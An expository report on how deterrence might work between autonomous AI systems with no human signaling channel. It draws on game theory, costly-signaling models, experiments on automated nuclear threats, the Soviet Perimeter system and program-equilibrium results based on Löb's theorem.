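# Deterrence between autonomous AI systems without human signaling channels

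## What is deterrence, and what changes when both sides are machines?

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. *Some Thoughts on Deterrence* (Vick, 1983), a short paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, finds the idea in Thucydides, where an envoy from Corcyra tells the Athenians that an alliance will make their enemies hesitate. For a long time afterward, deterrence was mainly a legal idea. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for example, supposed that a criminal weighs the punishment against the profit. Nuclear weapons made deterrence central to military strategy. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces, whose chief purpose had been to win wars, would now have to prevent them.

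In all of this, people made the decisions on both sides. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, examines how deterrence changes when machines do some of the thinking. This report covers a narrower case, in which AI systems choose the moves on both sides and nobody passes messages between them. A human signaling channel is any means by which people on two sides convey intentions, such as a hotline, a speech, a diplomatic note or a deliberate show of force. Without one, an AI system can learn about its opponent only from the opponent's actions or code.

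### Punishment, denial and assurance

Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker afterward, whether or not the attack succeeds. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by placing enough troops on the border to stall an invasion, or by defending a computer network so well that an intruder would waste the effort. Strategists have generally thought denial more reliable because an attacker can see the troops, whereas punishment depends on a decision that the defender has yet to make and may not want to make then. This difference probably matters more when people on the two sides aren't communicating. A machine can measure defenses, but to assess a threat of punishment it has to predict how another machine will act in a situation that may never have arisen.

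To deter, a threat of punishment must be capable and credible. The political scientist Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, defines a capable threat as one that would hurt the target enough that it prefers the status quo to having the threat carried out. A fine smaller than the profit from the offense lacks capability, however certain the fine. A threat is credible to the degree that the target expects the defender to carry it out. The target must also know which act will bring the punishment, so somebody or something has to communicate the threat. Finally, the target needs assurance that it won't receive the same punishment even if it refrains. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an article on nuclear strategy, includes both communication and such reassurance among the conditions for a threat to work.

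Assurance gets the least attention, but a target that expects to suffer whether or not it attacks has no reason to hold back. In Vick's phrase, each side must believe that the other sees it as "neither a wimp nor bully". Opponents attack a weak state because they can do so without consequence, and a bully's neighbors would rather attack first than wait to be attacked.

### The deterrence condition

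A little algebra ties these requirements together. Suppose an attacker gains G if no punishment follows, loses L if punishment does follow, and gets nothing by leaving things alone. It puts the probability of punishment at p. An attack is then worth, on average,

(1 − p)G − pL

and the threat deters when that sum is below zero. Collecting the terms in p gives G < p(G + L), or

p > G / (G + L).

With G = 20 and L = 80, the threshold is 20/100, or 20 percent. At p = 0.3, the expected value of attacking is 14 − 24 = −10, so a calculating attacker does not attack. At p = 0.1, it is 18 − 8 = 10, so the attacker goes ahead. Vick does the same calculation with a prize and a penalty of 10 each and gets a threshold of one half.

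The defender can therefore raise the penalty (L), reduce the prize (G) or increase the attacker's expectation of being punished. Raising L from 80 to 180 halves the threshold to 10 percent. Denial reduces G. If defenses cut the value of an attack from 20 to 5, the threshold falls to about 6 percent with L still at 80.

The same model can include assurance. Let r be the probability that the target suffers the loss L even though it did nothing. Waiting is now worth −rL instead of zero, and the threshold becomes (G + rL) / (G + L). If r is 10 percent, the defender's punishment must look at least 28 percent likely to deter an attack, up from 20 percent. If r is 50 percent, the threshold is 60 percent. An erratic defender, such as one whose automated systems misfire, must therefore seem more likely to punish real attacks than a steady one.

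Vick calls the numbers arbitrary and doubts that leaders calculate this way. He also distrusts the formula's apparent implication that a terrible enough L makes almost any p sufficient. He cites experimental psychologists' finding that most people treat a very small chance of a very bad outcome as no chance, as they do when they board an airplane. Whether an artificial agent does the same depends on its design. A program that computes expected values will count a one-in-a-million catastrophe, but one that learned from ten thousand trial runs has almost certainly never encountered such an event, so it may act as if the risk were zero.

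### Two small games

In the condition above, p is given. When both sides choose, p depends on what the other side finds worth doing, so the problem belongs to game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how interacting choices produce outcomes that perhaps none of the choosers intended. Its basic tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

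The tables below rank each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first. "Cooperate" means leaving the other side alone, and "defect" means attacking or exploiting it. The first table is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects. In the version in Brilliant's *Game Theory*, a suspect who defects serves no time instead of one year if the other cooperates, and two years instead of three if the other defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both suspects would prefer mutual cooperation. In a single round, nothing can deter defection because there is no later move in which to punish it. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to a defection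 in a later round, and most experiments on punishment between algorithms use repeated games of this sort.

Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other, differs only in that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, the equilibria are the two outcomes where one side defects and the other gives way. Many Cold War theorists modeled nuclear rivalry as chicken, but Zagare objects that the game cannot explain the peace they wanted to explain. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either side would do better by defecting while the other cooperates. To derive mutual restraint from chicken, a theorist has to assume that players are rational when a threat deters them but irrational when they threaten mutual destruction themselves.

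Zagare's remedy is to have the players move in turn and to require that every move, including a threatened one, be rational for the player when the time comes to make it. A challenger decides whether to make a demand, a defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger then backs down or fights. If war is the worst outcome for both, the defender would resist, knowing that the challenger would then back down. The challenger foresees this and makes no demand, so deterrence succeeds even though neither side would find it rational to fight. If the challenger instead prefers war to backing down, the defender, who still prefers conceding to war, would give in. The challenger therefore makes the demand, and deterrence fails even though the defender's preferences are the same as before. To predict whether its threat will hold, a machine therefore needs information about the other machine's preferences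 as well as its own. People exchange this information, honestly or not, when they talk.

Deterrence can also fail when one side attacks because it fears being attacked first. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that the other may strike. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) expressed this fear as a probability of attack, with a threshold above which striking first looks better than waiting.

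### Agents that learn

Artificial agents don't have to reason through any of this. A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action, and a programmer can write one by hand. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead finds its policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy to favor actions that led to higher rewards. When two such agents are trained against each other, each is part of the other's environment, so an action that once led to a high reward may stop doing so as the other agent's policy changes.

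An agent that learns only from rewards can come to avoid attacking without representing a threat, if attacks in training tended to bring losses. But to learn this, it must have carried out attacks, either for real or in simulation. A head of government can decide against a nuclear war from a description alone, without anyone ever having fought one. Unlike an agent that learns only from rewards, a language model may also learn some of this from descriptions, because it trains on human writing.

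### What the human channel does

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how much deterrence can depend on communication. President Kennedy declared on television that the United States would treat a nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack and would retaliate. The speech stated both the threat and the red line, the act that would trigger it. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the crisis, Kennedy wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to explain the accident. Kennedy also offered Khrushchev a way out by promising publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. The letters and meetings gave both governments time, so that neither had to act on its worst guess about the other's intentions.

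Without a channel, the two sides have to do all of this through their behavior. Some of it still works tolerably well. If an agent responds to every crossing of a boundary, and to nothing short of one, the other side can learn where the boundary is after a few incidents. Explaining an accident is much harder, because a stray plane and a scouting plane can fly the same course, and it is the apology that distinguishes them. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defense publication, identifies the difficulty of telling autonomous systems' errors from deliberate hostile acts as one of the main ways such systems drive escalation.

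*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that faster systems and compressed decisions will also leave less room to de-escalate. There is a little evidence for this from RAND's wargame, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. However, this was a single exploratory game with human players, who even changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. It therefore offers only indirect evidence about deterrence between machines without people.

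The human signaling channel also has a drawback, which is that people use it to bluff. The same article on nuclear strategy notes that deterrence can fail between rational opponents because each has reasons to misrepresent its resolve. If machines had a better way of knowing each other's intentions, they might lose less than people would by not having this channel.

### How one machine can read another

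The crudest way to infer a threat is to watch single actions, such as a missile launch, a price cut or a blocked connection. But a threat concerns what a system would do if something else happened first, and a single action only shows what the system did. One retaliation shows that the system can retaliate, but not what provoked it or whether the system would do it again.

An agent that has observed many of its opponent's actions can try to infer the policy behind them. This is closer to what deterrence needs, because a policy includes what the opponent would do if attacked. But an agent that would never retaliate and one that would retaliate after any attack leave identical records until somebody attacks, which is what deterrence is meant to prevent. Telling them apart requires probing, and even that is slow. Suppose an agent makes ten small incursions and is punished three times. Its best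 estimate of p is 30 percent, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent, which includes the 20 percent threshold from the earlier example. The ten incursions may also have started the conflict. The opponent may be learning as well, in which case the policy that produced its early responses no longer exists.

Inspecting a program's code can reveal a threat without an attack to test it. If the code contains an instruction to retaliate after an attack, a reader can find it and can also see that nothing happens otherwise. Human negotiators have never been able to offer this evidence. The reader must still verify that the code shown is the code running, and much of modern AI consists of large tables of learned numbers in which no such instruction appears. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation,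 lists mutual simulation and transparency among the directions for research on commitment and trust. It also lists extortion among the risks under that heading, and an open program would make an extortionist's threat as easy to read as a defender's.

### What evidence there is

Fully autonomous deterrence, in which AI systems on both sides make the threats and choose the attacks, is mostly hypothetical, but some of its parts exist. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, though they were already trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to commanders. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes software that selects targets and directs force as already fielded in Ukraine and Russia. In both wars and markets, though, people still own the systems, set their goals and can telephone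 each other.

Theories of deterrence between machines remain mostly untested. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes its subject as largely speculative, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) said researchers had done little to test the claim that AI destabilizes deterrence. The available evidence comes from partial analogues. Pricing algorithms interact thousands of times and can punish each other without exchanging messages, but only profit is at stake. Agents that train together in simulated worlds can attack and retaliate, but usually in settings much simpler than any real conflict. Language models in simulated crises deal with threats of war, but only in text and with nothing of their own to lose. In a flash crash, a very fast fall and recovery in prices, trading algorithms react to each other at full speed with real money, but they were not designed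 for deterrence.

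## Can a threat be believed when no person makes it?

A defender wants the attacker to expect punishment even when carrying it out would hurt the defender too. The economist Thomas Schelling studied an extreme case of this problem during the Cold War, when the United States threatened nuclear war to protect its allies even though such a war would have destroyed the United States as well. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces Schelling's answer to the economics of bargaining. A buyer has a reason to lie when announcing a final offer, but a seller who can see that the buyer has no more money hardly needs the announcement. Schelling concluded that a government making a threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying it out.

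An actor commits, in this sense, by removing or penalizing its own later options so that it will carry out a threat or keep a promise. In the game of chicken, a driver commits by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver sees this and can then only swerve or crash.

Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance." A government that would never choose nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely. He compared this to two mountain climbers tied together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but one of them can move closer to the edge, which raises the chance that both fall. If an attacker stands to gain 20 and to lose 980 in a war, the threshold G / (G + L) is 2 percent, so a defender can deter it by creating a 3 percent risk of war that neither side controls. Governments create such risks clumsily, for instance by moving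 forces close to the enemy, whereas a programmer could write a lottery into the code. An opponent watching from outside would have trouble noticing the lottery. Even after 100 incursions, there is about a 5 percent chance that a 3 percent lottery has never come up.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Some defenders would fight but cannot prove it, because a defender that would back down has every reason to make the same claims. Resolved defenders need a costly signal, an action that reveals resolve because an unresolved actor would not find it worthwhile. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by spending something now, whatever happens later, as when a country mobilizes troops. Or a leader can tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if an opponent issues a challenge and the leader backs down. The penalty Fearon had in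 mind was audience costs, the harm a leader suffers at home for failing to follow through.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Fearon's model. The example here multiplies the paper's illustrative figures by 100. A defender holds something that a challenger wants. A resolved defender values it at 300 and an unresolved one at 80. War subtracts 150 from the defender's payoff, and the defender wins 60 percent of the time. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 300 − 150 = 30 to the resolved defender, more than the zero it gets by giving up. For the unresolved defender, fighting is worth 0.6 × 80 − 150 = −102, so it gives up.

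A war loses the challenger 40 units of value whether or not it wins, and it wins the prize 40 percent of the time. If the defender is sure to fight, the challenger attacks only if it values the prize at more than 100. If challengers' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 250, a reputation for resolve deters 40 percent of challengers.

A false reputation is therefore worth 0.4 × 80 = 32 to an unresolved defender, so it will not spend 33 to get one. A resolved defender gains 0.4 × (300 − 30) = 108 when challengers recognize its resolve, so it will spend 33. Challengers can then tell the two apart by whether they spend it.

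With tied hands, a bluffing defender incurs the penalty only in the 60 percent of cases where the challenger attacks anyway. Bluffing is worth 32 − 0.6t, where t is the penalty, so it is not worthwhile once t exceeds about 53. The resolved defender never incurs the penalty, because it fights. This is why Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, and that in equilibrium they do not bluff with either signal.

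Tying hands also makes war more likely. Suppose that challengers' values run only to 150, so that a firm defender deters two thirds of them, and that the penalty for backing down is above 102. Once locked in, an unresolved defender would rather fight than back down. Locking itself in is worth 2/3 × 80 − 1/3 × 102, or about 19, which is better than surrendering the prize. The defender therefore locks itself in, and when one of the remaining third attacks, the two sides go to war in a dispute where the defender would otherwise have conceded.

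### What a machine can send

An AI system has no voters to punish it for backing down, and audience costs in the ordinary sense fall on its owner. The system may build a record of conduct, but the owner can retrain it, replace it or run it under another name, so the record does not constrain it the way a politician's record does.

Using up fuel, ammunition, money or computing time shows a machine's resolve only if the machine counts the use as a loss. An agent whose reward ignores fuel will burn the same amount whether or not it is willing to carry out its threat. A government watching another mobilize can assume that money and soldiers' time matter to the other side. A machine watching another machine would need to know something about the other's objective before it could infer resolve from the resources it used.

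*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's. Installment costs fall due over time, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the signaler can recover some of them by carrying out the threat. Both seem feasible for machines. A system could keep up an expensive patrol for months, or place a deposit that it gets back only if it retaliates after an attack. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal could improve credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. The subjects were people, though, and an artificial observer might weigh the same costs differently.

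The other option is to lock the machine into a rule. A program with no instruction for backing down cannot back down, however great the potential losses. Reiter lists automatic commitment as one of five ways of tying one's hands that Schelling described. The other four are brinkmanship, alliances and public promises, small "tripwire" forces stationed abroad, and leaders who seem mad. The best-known version of automatic commitment is the doomsday machine. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined it in 1960 as a caricature of the prevailing view of nuclear war, which he thought was absurd. The machine was a computer linked to enough bombs to destroy the Earth, and it would set them off automatically if anyone attacked the United States.

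### Automated threats put to people

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They adopt Schelling's theory that a computer takes no account of whether a launch would be suicidal unless a programmer makes it do so. Public promises and high alert levels still leave the launch decision to a person, who may decide against it. An automated system removes more of this choice, though people must still build it, switch it on and choose not to override it.

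In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically when Russia's early-warning sensors detect the NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is running.

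The first study, in September 2023, had 800 respondents from the British public, each of whom read one version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 more. Its softer wording left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. The third, in October 2024, had 117 respondents, all Members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order. Respondents' estimates of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line measure credibility. Their answers on whether Britain should join in crossing it measure willingness to back down.

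| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to back down | Up: 20% "strongly opposed" crossing the line, against 10.9% | Not significant, though in the same direction | Up: support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points |
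| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Up by more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

Only the first sample showed both main effects. People in the second found the automated threat more credible but were not significantly more willing to give in, while the MPs were more willing to give in but did not find the threat more credible. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article for general readers, says that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. This is a fair summary of the first study but omits the differences among the three. Even in the first study, between 42 and 47 percent of respondents supported crossing the line.

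Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and may have wanted to avoid the uncertainty itself. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make a retreat easier to justify to voters. Neither explanation applies easily to an artificial opponent. An AI system has no voters, and in the deterrence condition only the average value of p matters. A program that maximizes expected value treats a confident estimate of 39 percent the same as a very uncertain one that averages 39 percent.

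An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, also compares these threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Making the threat explicit moved the MPs more than automating it did. Compared with the vague warning, an explicit nuclear threat under human control raised the chance of nuclear use they expected by nearly four points. Automating the explicit threat added about half a point, which was not significant. On a seven-point scale of willingness to back down, the explicit threat added 0.39 and automation another 0.18.

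In every version of the scenario, Putin announced the red line in public, and whenever the threat was explicitly nuclear, intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order. People then judged the threat. The experiments show that automation can sometimes make people take a spoken threat more seriously. They don't show how a machine would judge another machine's unannounced rule, which matters when there is no human channel.

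### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built the nearest thing to Kahn's machine, a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear attack. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it checked its communications link to the leadership. According to Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, the system stayed dormant if the link worked. If the link was dead, the system bypassed the usual chain of command and gave launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker. Special command missiles could then fly over the Soviet missile fields and transmit the launch orders by radio.

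Accounts differ on how automatic this was. RAND has described Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button, and Reiter concludes that Perimeter never gave computers the ability to start a nuclear war. These descriptions are compatible if "automated" refers to detecting an attack and transferring authority. The launch seems to have depended on a person who could have refused. In September 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a computerized early warning of an American missile attack, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command.

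Perimeter also makes a poor test of Schelling's theory because the Soviet government kept it secret, and even a binding commitment cannot deter an adversary that does not know about it. *The Dead Hand* (Smith 2009) describes a test on 13 November 1984, in which a missile took off from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, and an intercontinental missile launched from a silo in Kazakhstan about forty minutes later. Western satellites recorded the launch, but it seemed unexceptional and was soon forgotten. As late as 2009, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called a magazine article about Perimeter a public unveiling.

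Perimeter may have had a different purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes *Wired* interviews in which two Soviet insiders said the system was meant to restrain their own side. A leader who feared losing the ability to strike back might launch on the first ambiguous warning, but one who knew retaliation was assured could wait for better information. Perimeter was thus a way to protect second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. This benefit does not depend on the enemy knowing about the system, so machines that cannot communicate could have it too. An AI system whose ability to retaliate will survive an attack has less need to react to every alarm.

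Reiter argues that governments generally avoid tying their hands. They prefer to keep a way out of unwanted wars, so they write flexible alliance treaties and try to show resolve by sinking costs. If Reiter is right, the owners of AI systems will seldom lock them into retaliation either, whatever they announce.

### A rule for signaling

Sawada and colleagues propose a less dangerous commitment. Before the defender learns how much it will care about a dispute, it commits to a rule for what it will visibly do at each level of resolve, but it stays free to fight or concede. A law could impose the rule, or an automated system could assess the stakes and carry out the prescribed action, such as firing ammunition where it harms nobody.

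DEFCON, the American system of military alert levels, already does part of this. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Soviets would notice at once if American forces lowered their readiness. He also complained that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts.

In the earlier example, a resolved defender had to spend 32 to make imitation unprofitable. Now suppose the cheapest visible action costs 10, and a fixed rule makes a resolved defender take it and an unresolved one do nothing. The unresolved defender can't imitate the resolved one even if it would like to, so the resolved defender only has to spend enough to look different, which is 10.

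The meaning of the signal can also reverse. Suppose the defender is resolved 80 percent of the time. If the rule makes the resolved defender act, the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it makes the unresolved defender act, the expected loss is only 2. Without any rule, it would be 0.8 × 32, or nearly 26. Sawada and colleagues find that the defender should reverse the signal whenever it is more likely than not to be resolved. Doing nothing then shows that the defender is resolved, and acting shows that it isn't. Under this rule, an unresolved defender loses 10 to reveal that it won't fight, and then loses the prize as well. It would rather break the rule when the time comes to act, so the scheme works only if the defender is unable to break it.

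The probability of war is the same as with ordinary sunk costs, because unresolved defenders still concede. Tied hands remain better for the defender if it can create a large enough penalty for backing down. If it can't, unresolved defenders start bluffing again. In the example, if the penalty cannot exceed 10 and half of defenders are resolved, every unresolved defender imitates the resolved ones. Challengers can no longer tell them apart, and the share deterred falls from 40 to 11 percent. Some of the challengers who attack then face a resolved defender, which leads to war. With penalties this small, the fixed rule deters more challengers and makes war less likely.

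The scheme looks well suited to machines, which can follow a rule without deviating from it. Sawada and colleagues cite Schwartz and Horowitz as evidence that automation can serve as commitment, but that evidence concerns what people believe. The model by Sawada and colleagues also assumes that the challenger observes the rule before the crisis, so somebody or something must make the rule known even without a human channel. A machine that had met mostly opponents whose displays meant strength would mistake inactivity under the reversed rule for weakness and attack the defender most willing to fight. Sawada and colleagues leave for future research the case in which the defender can alter the plan or intervene in the algorithm.

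### When the other side sees the commitment imperfectly

The economist Kyle Bagwell raised a more basic objection in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995). Even slight noise in observing a commitment can destroy its value, at least when neither side randomizes its choices.

In the example below, a defender chooses whether to lock its system into retaliating. The attacker gains 20 by attacking a defender that stays free, because that defender concedes, and loses 80 by attacking a locked one. Locking lowers the defender's payoff by 5 even in peacetime, because of maintenance and the risk of false alarms. The defender's payoff is listed first.

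| | Attacker refrains | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender locks** | 95, 0 | 0, −80 |
| **Defender stays free** | 100, 0 | 60, 20 |

If the attacker sees the defender's choice perfectly, it attacks a free defender but not a locked one. The defender therefore locks, because locking yields 95 and staying free yields 60.

Now suppose the attacker relies on a sensor that is right 99 percent of the time, and both sides expect the defender to lock for certain. If the sensor reads "free," the attacker must conclude that the reading is wrong, so it does not attack whatever the sensor reads. But then the defender can stay free, save the 5 and still not be attacked, so it has no reason to lock as expected. In the only equilibrium in pure strategies, the defender stays free and the attacker attacks, just as if the attacker had no sensor. The same argument holds for a sensor that is right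 99.99 percent of the time.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players randomize. In the example, let the defender lock about 96 percent of the time. A reading of "free" is now informative, because some defenders really are free. By Bayes' rule, the chance that such a reading comes from a locked defender is

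(0.961 × 0.01) / (0.961 × 0.01 + 0.039 × 0.99) ≈ 0.20.

This equals the attacker's threshold, 20 / (20 + 80), so the attacker expects the same payoff whether or not it attacks. If it attacks after about 13 percent of "free" readings and never after a "locked" one, the defender expects the same payoff whether or not it locks, and neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The defender averages about 94.9, close to the 95 it would get with a perfect sensor, and is attacked about once in 160 encounters. As the noise disappears, the outcome approaches that of perfect commitment.

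Van Damme and Hurkens showed that such an equilibrium exists quite generally and gave a theory of why players should select it. Their reply shows that commitment can still have value in principle, but I would not count on learning agents finding this equilibrium. Each side is indifferent between its options, so its own rewards give it no reason to keep mixing them in the right proportions. The equilibrium in which the attacker always attacks also remains.

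Bagwell's argument also applies only if locking leaves the defender worse off in peacetime. Otherwise, the defender has no reason to secretly remain unlocked, and the commitment can still work with a noisy sensor. Real systems need maintenance and sometimes misfire, so locking probably does leave the defender worse off.

### Hidden overrides

In this example the attacker at least learns something from the sensor. A hidden override could leave the attacker with no information. An owner can announce that a system will retaliate automatically but secretly keep a switch that stops it. Petrov's false alarm is a good reason to want such a switch. The owner also has a good reason to hide it, because the threat works better if the attacker thinks nobody can intervene.

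If the attacker cannot detect the switch, the defender does better by staying free, whether the attacker refrains (100 against 95 in the table above) or attacks (60 against 0). Every defender that can hide a switch therefore keeps one. The attacker expects this, so it does not believe the threat and attacks.

In practice, an attacker may not know whether the system's owner can or would stop it from retaliating. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated threat can gain credibility as long as the other side sees some chance that the system is really on. Suppose an attacker sees a 70 percent chance that an override exists, and thinks the owner would use it 90 percent of the time. The chance of retaliation is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37 percent. If the attacker would gain 20 without retaliation and lose 80 with it, any chance above 20 percent is enough to deter it, so the threat works. If it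 would lose only 20, the threshold rises to 50 percent and the threat fails. A catastrophic threat can therefore deter despite considerable doubt about overrides, but a modest one, such as a trading program's threat to cut prices, needs stronger evidence that it will be carried out.

The British experiments are weak evidence that overrides matter. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision, the effect on the public's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant, although the effect on credibility remained. The two studies used different samples, so the change in wording may not explain the difference.

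Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, staking its reputation on public statements or sending private messages. Only the demonstration is available without a human channel. An owner can also visibly give a system more autonomy, as players did in RAND's wargame, but an observer cannot see whether the owner can take it back. A test launch proves that the machine can fire but not that nobody can stop it, because an override does not show in the system's behavior until somebody uses it. The attacker would have to inspect the code and the controls around it to rule out an override.

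## What changes if each side can read the other's program?

Game theorists use a program game to study what happens when each side can inspect the other's code. Instead of choosing a move, each side submits a program that takes the other program's text as input and outputs a move. The two moves determine the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither side could do better by submitting a different program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced it in 2004.

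The prisoner's dilemma can serve as a small model of deterrence, with "hold fire" in place of "cooperate" and "strike" in place of "defect."

| | B holds fire | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Compared with peace, a side that strikes gains 1 if the other holds fire and loses 2 if the other strikes too. The deterrence condition therefore gives a threshold of 1/3. In a single round between ordinary players, p is zero, so both sides strike.

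### Recognizing an exact copy

The simplest program that changes this result compares its own text with the other program's. It holds fire if the two match character for character and strikes otherwise. If both sides run this program, both hold fire and get 2 each. A side that switches to any other program faces a strike and gets at most 0, so neither side switches. The threat works without a second round because the program detects a switch before either side moves.

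Two programs that always strike are also in equilibrium, so open code makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. The copy-checking program is also fragile, because an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make two otherwise identical programs strike each other. Rival governments that write their code separately would never produce the same text, and without a channel they cannot agree on one.

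### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. In the terms used here, their program holds fire if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will hold fire against it, and otherwise it strikes.

This program holds fire only if it can prove that its opponent will too. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so no opponent can strike the program while it holds fire. The search for a proof therefore fails against a program that always strikes, but easily succeeds against one that always holds fire.

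Two copies of the program will both hold fire. Each does so only if it can prove that the other will, and strikes otherwise. What each can prove depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on, but both searches still succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove, for some statement, that if the statement is provable then it is true, the system can also prove the statement itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the theorem as follows.

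1. Let P be the statement that the two copies hold fire.
2. The code implies that if P is provable, P is true, because the search would find the proof and the program would then hold fire. The proof system can establish this from the code alone.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Both searches find the proof, and both programs hold fire.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then both copies hold fire." Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof that both copies hold fire, and by step 2, they then do. This shows that if S is provable, both copies hold fire, which is S itself. The argument is therefore a proof of S, so S is provable and both copies hold fire.

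A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) showed that two copies still cooperate when each considers only proofs up to a fixed length, as long as the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified this and many other outcomes with the proof checker Lean, in about 159,000 lines of code. They reasoned about the programs instead of running them, because searching every proof of the required length would take far too long.

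### Which default keeps the peace?

A defender might prefer a program that seems less aggressive, one that strikes only if it finds proof that the other side will strike. This program puts the ordinary idea of deterrence into code, but two copies of it will strike each other.

Löb's theorem again explains this, with "both strike" as the statement P. A proof that both will strike would make both strike, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it. If each side does whatever it expects of the other, mutual peace and mutual attack are both consistent outcomes, and which one occurs depends on which one the programs try to prove.

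A program that holds fire by default also does badly against one that strikes by default. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the first holds fire while the second strikes, which settled a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. The two programs are identical except that "hold fire" and "strike" are swapped, so by symmetry they must make opposite moves. The program that strikes by default never holds fire against an opponent that strikes, so it must be the one that strikes.

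Critch, Dennis and Russell argue that researchers should study how such programs interact even when their designers have not chosen an equilibrium. For example, two programs that hold fire by default aren't in equilibrium, because either side would gain by switching its default to firing. Yet a well-meaning designer could easily submit such a program.

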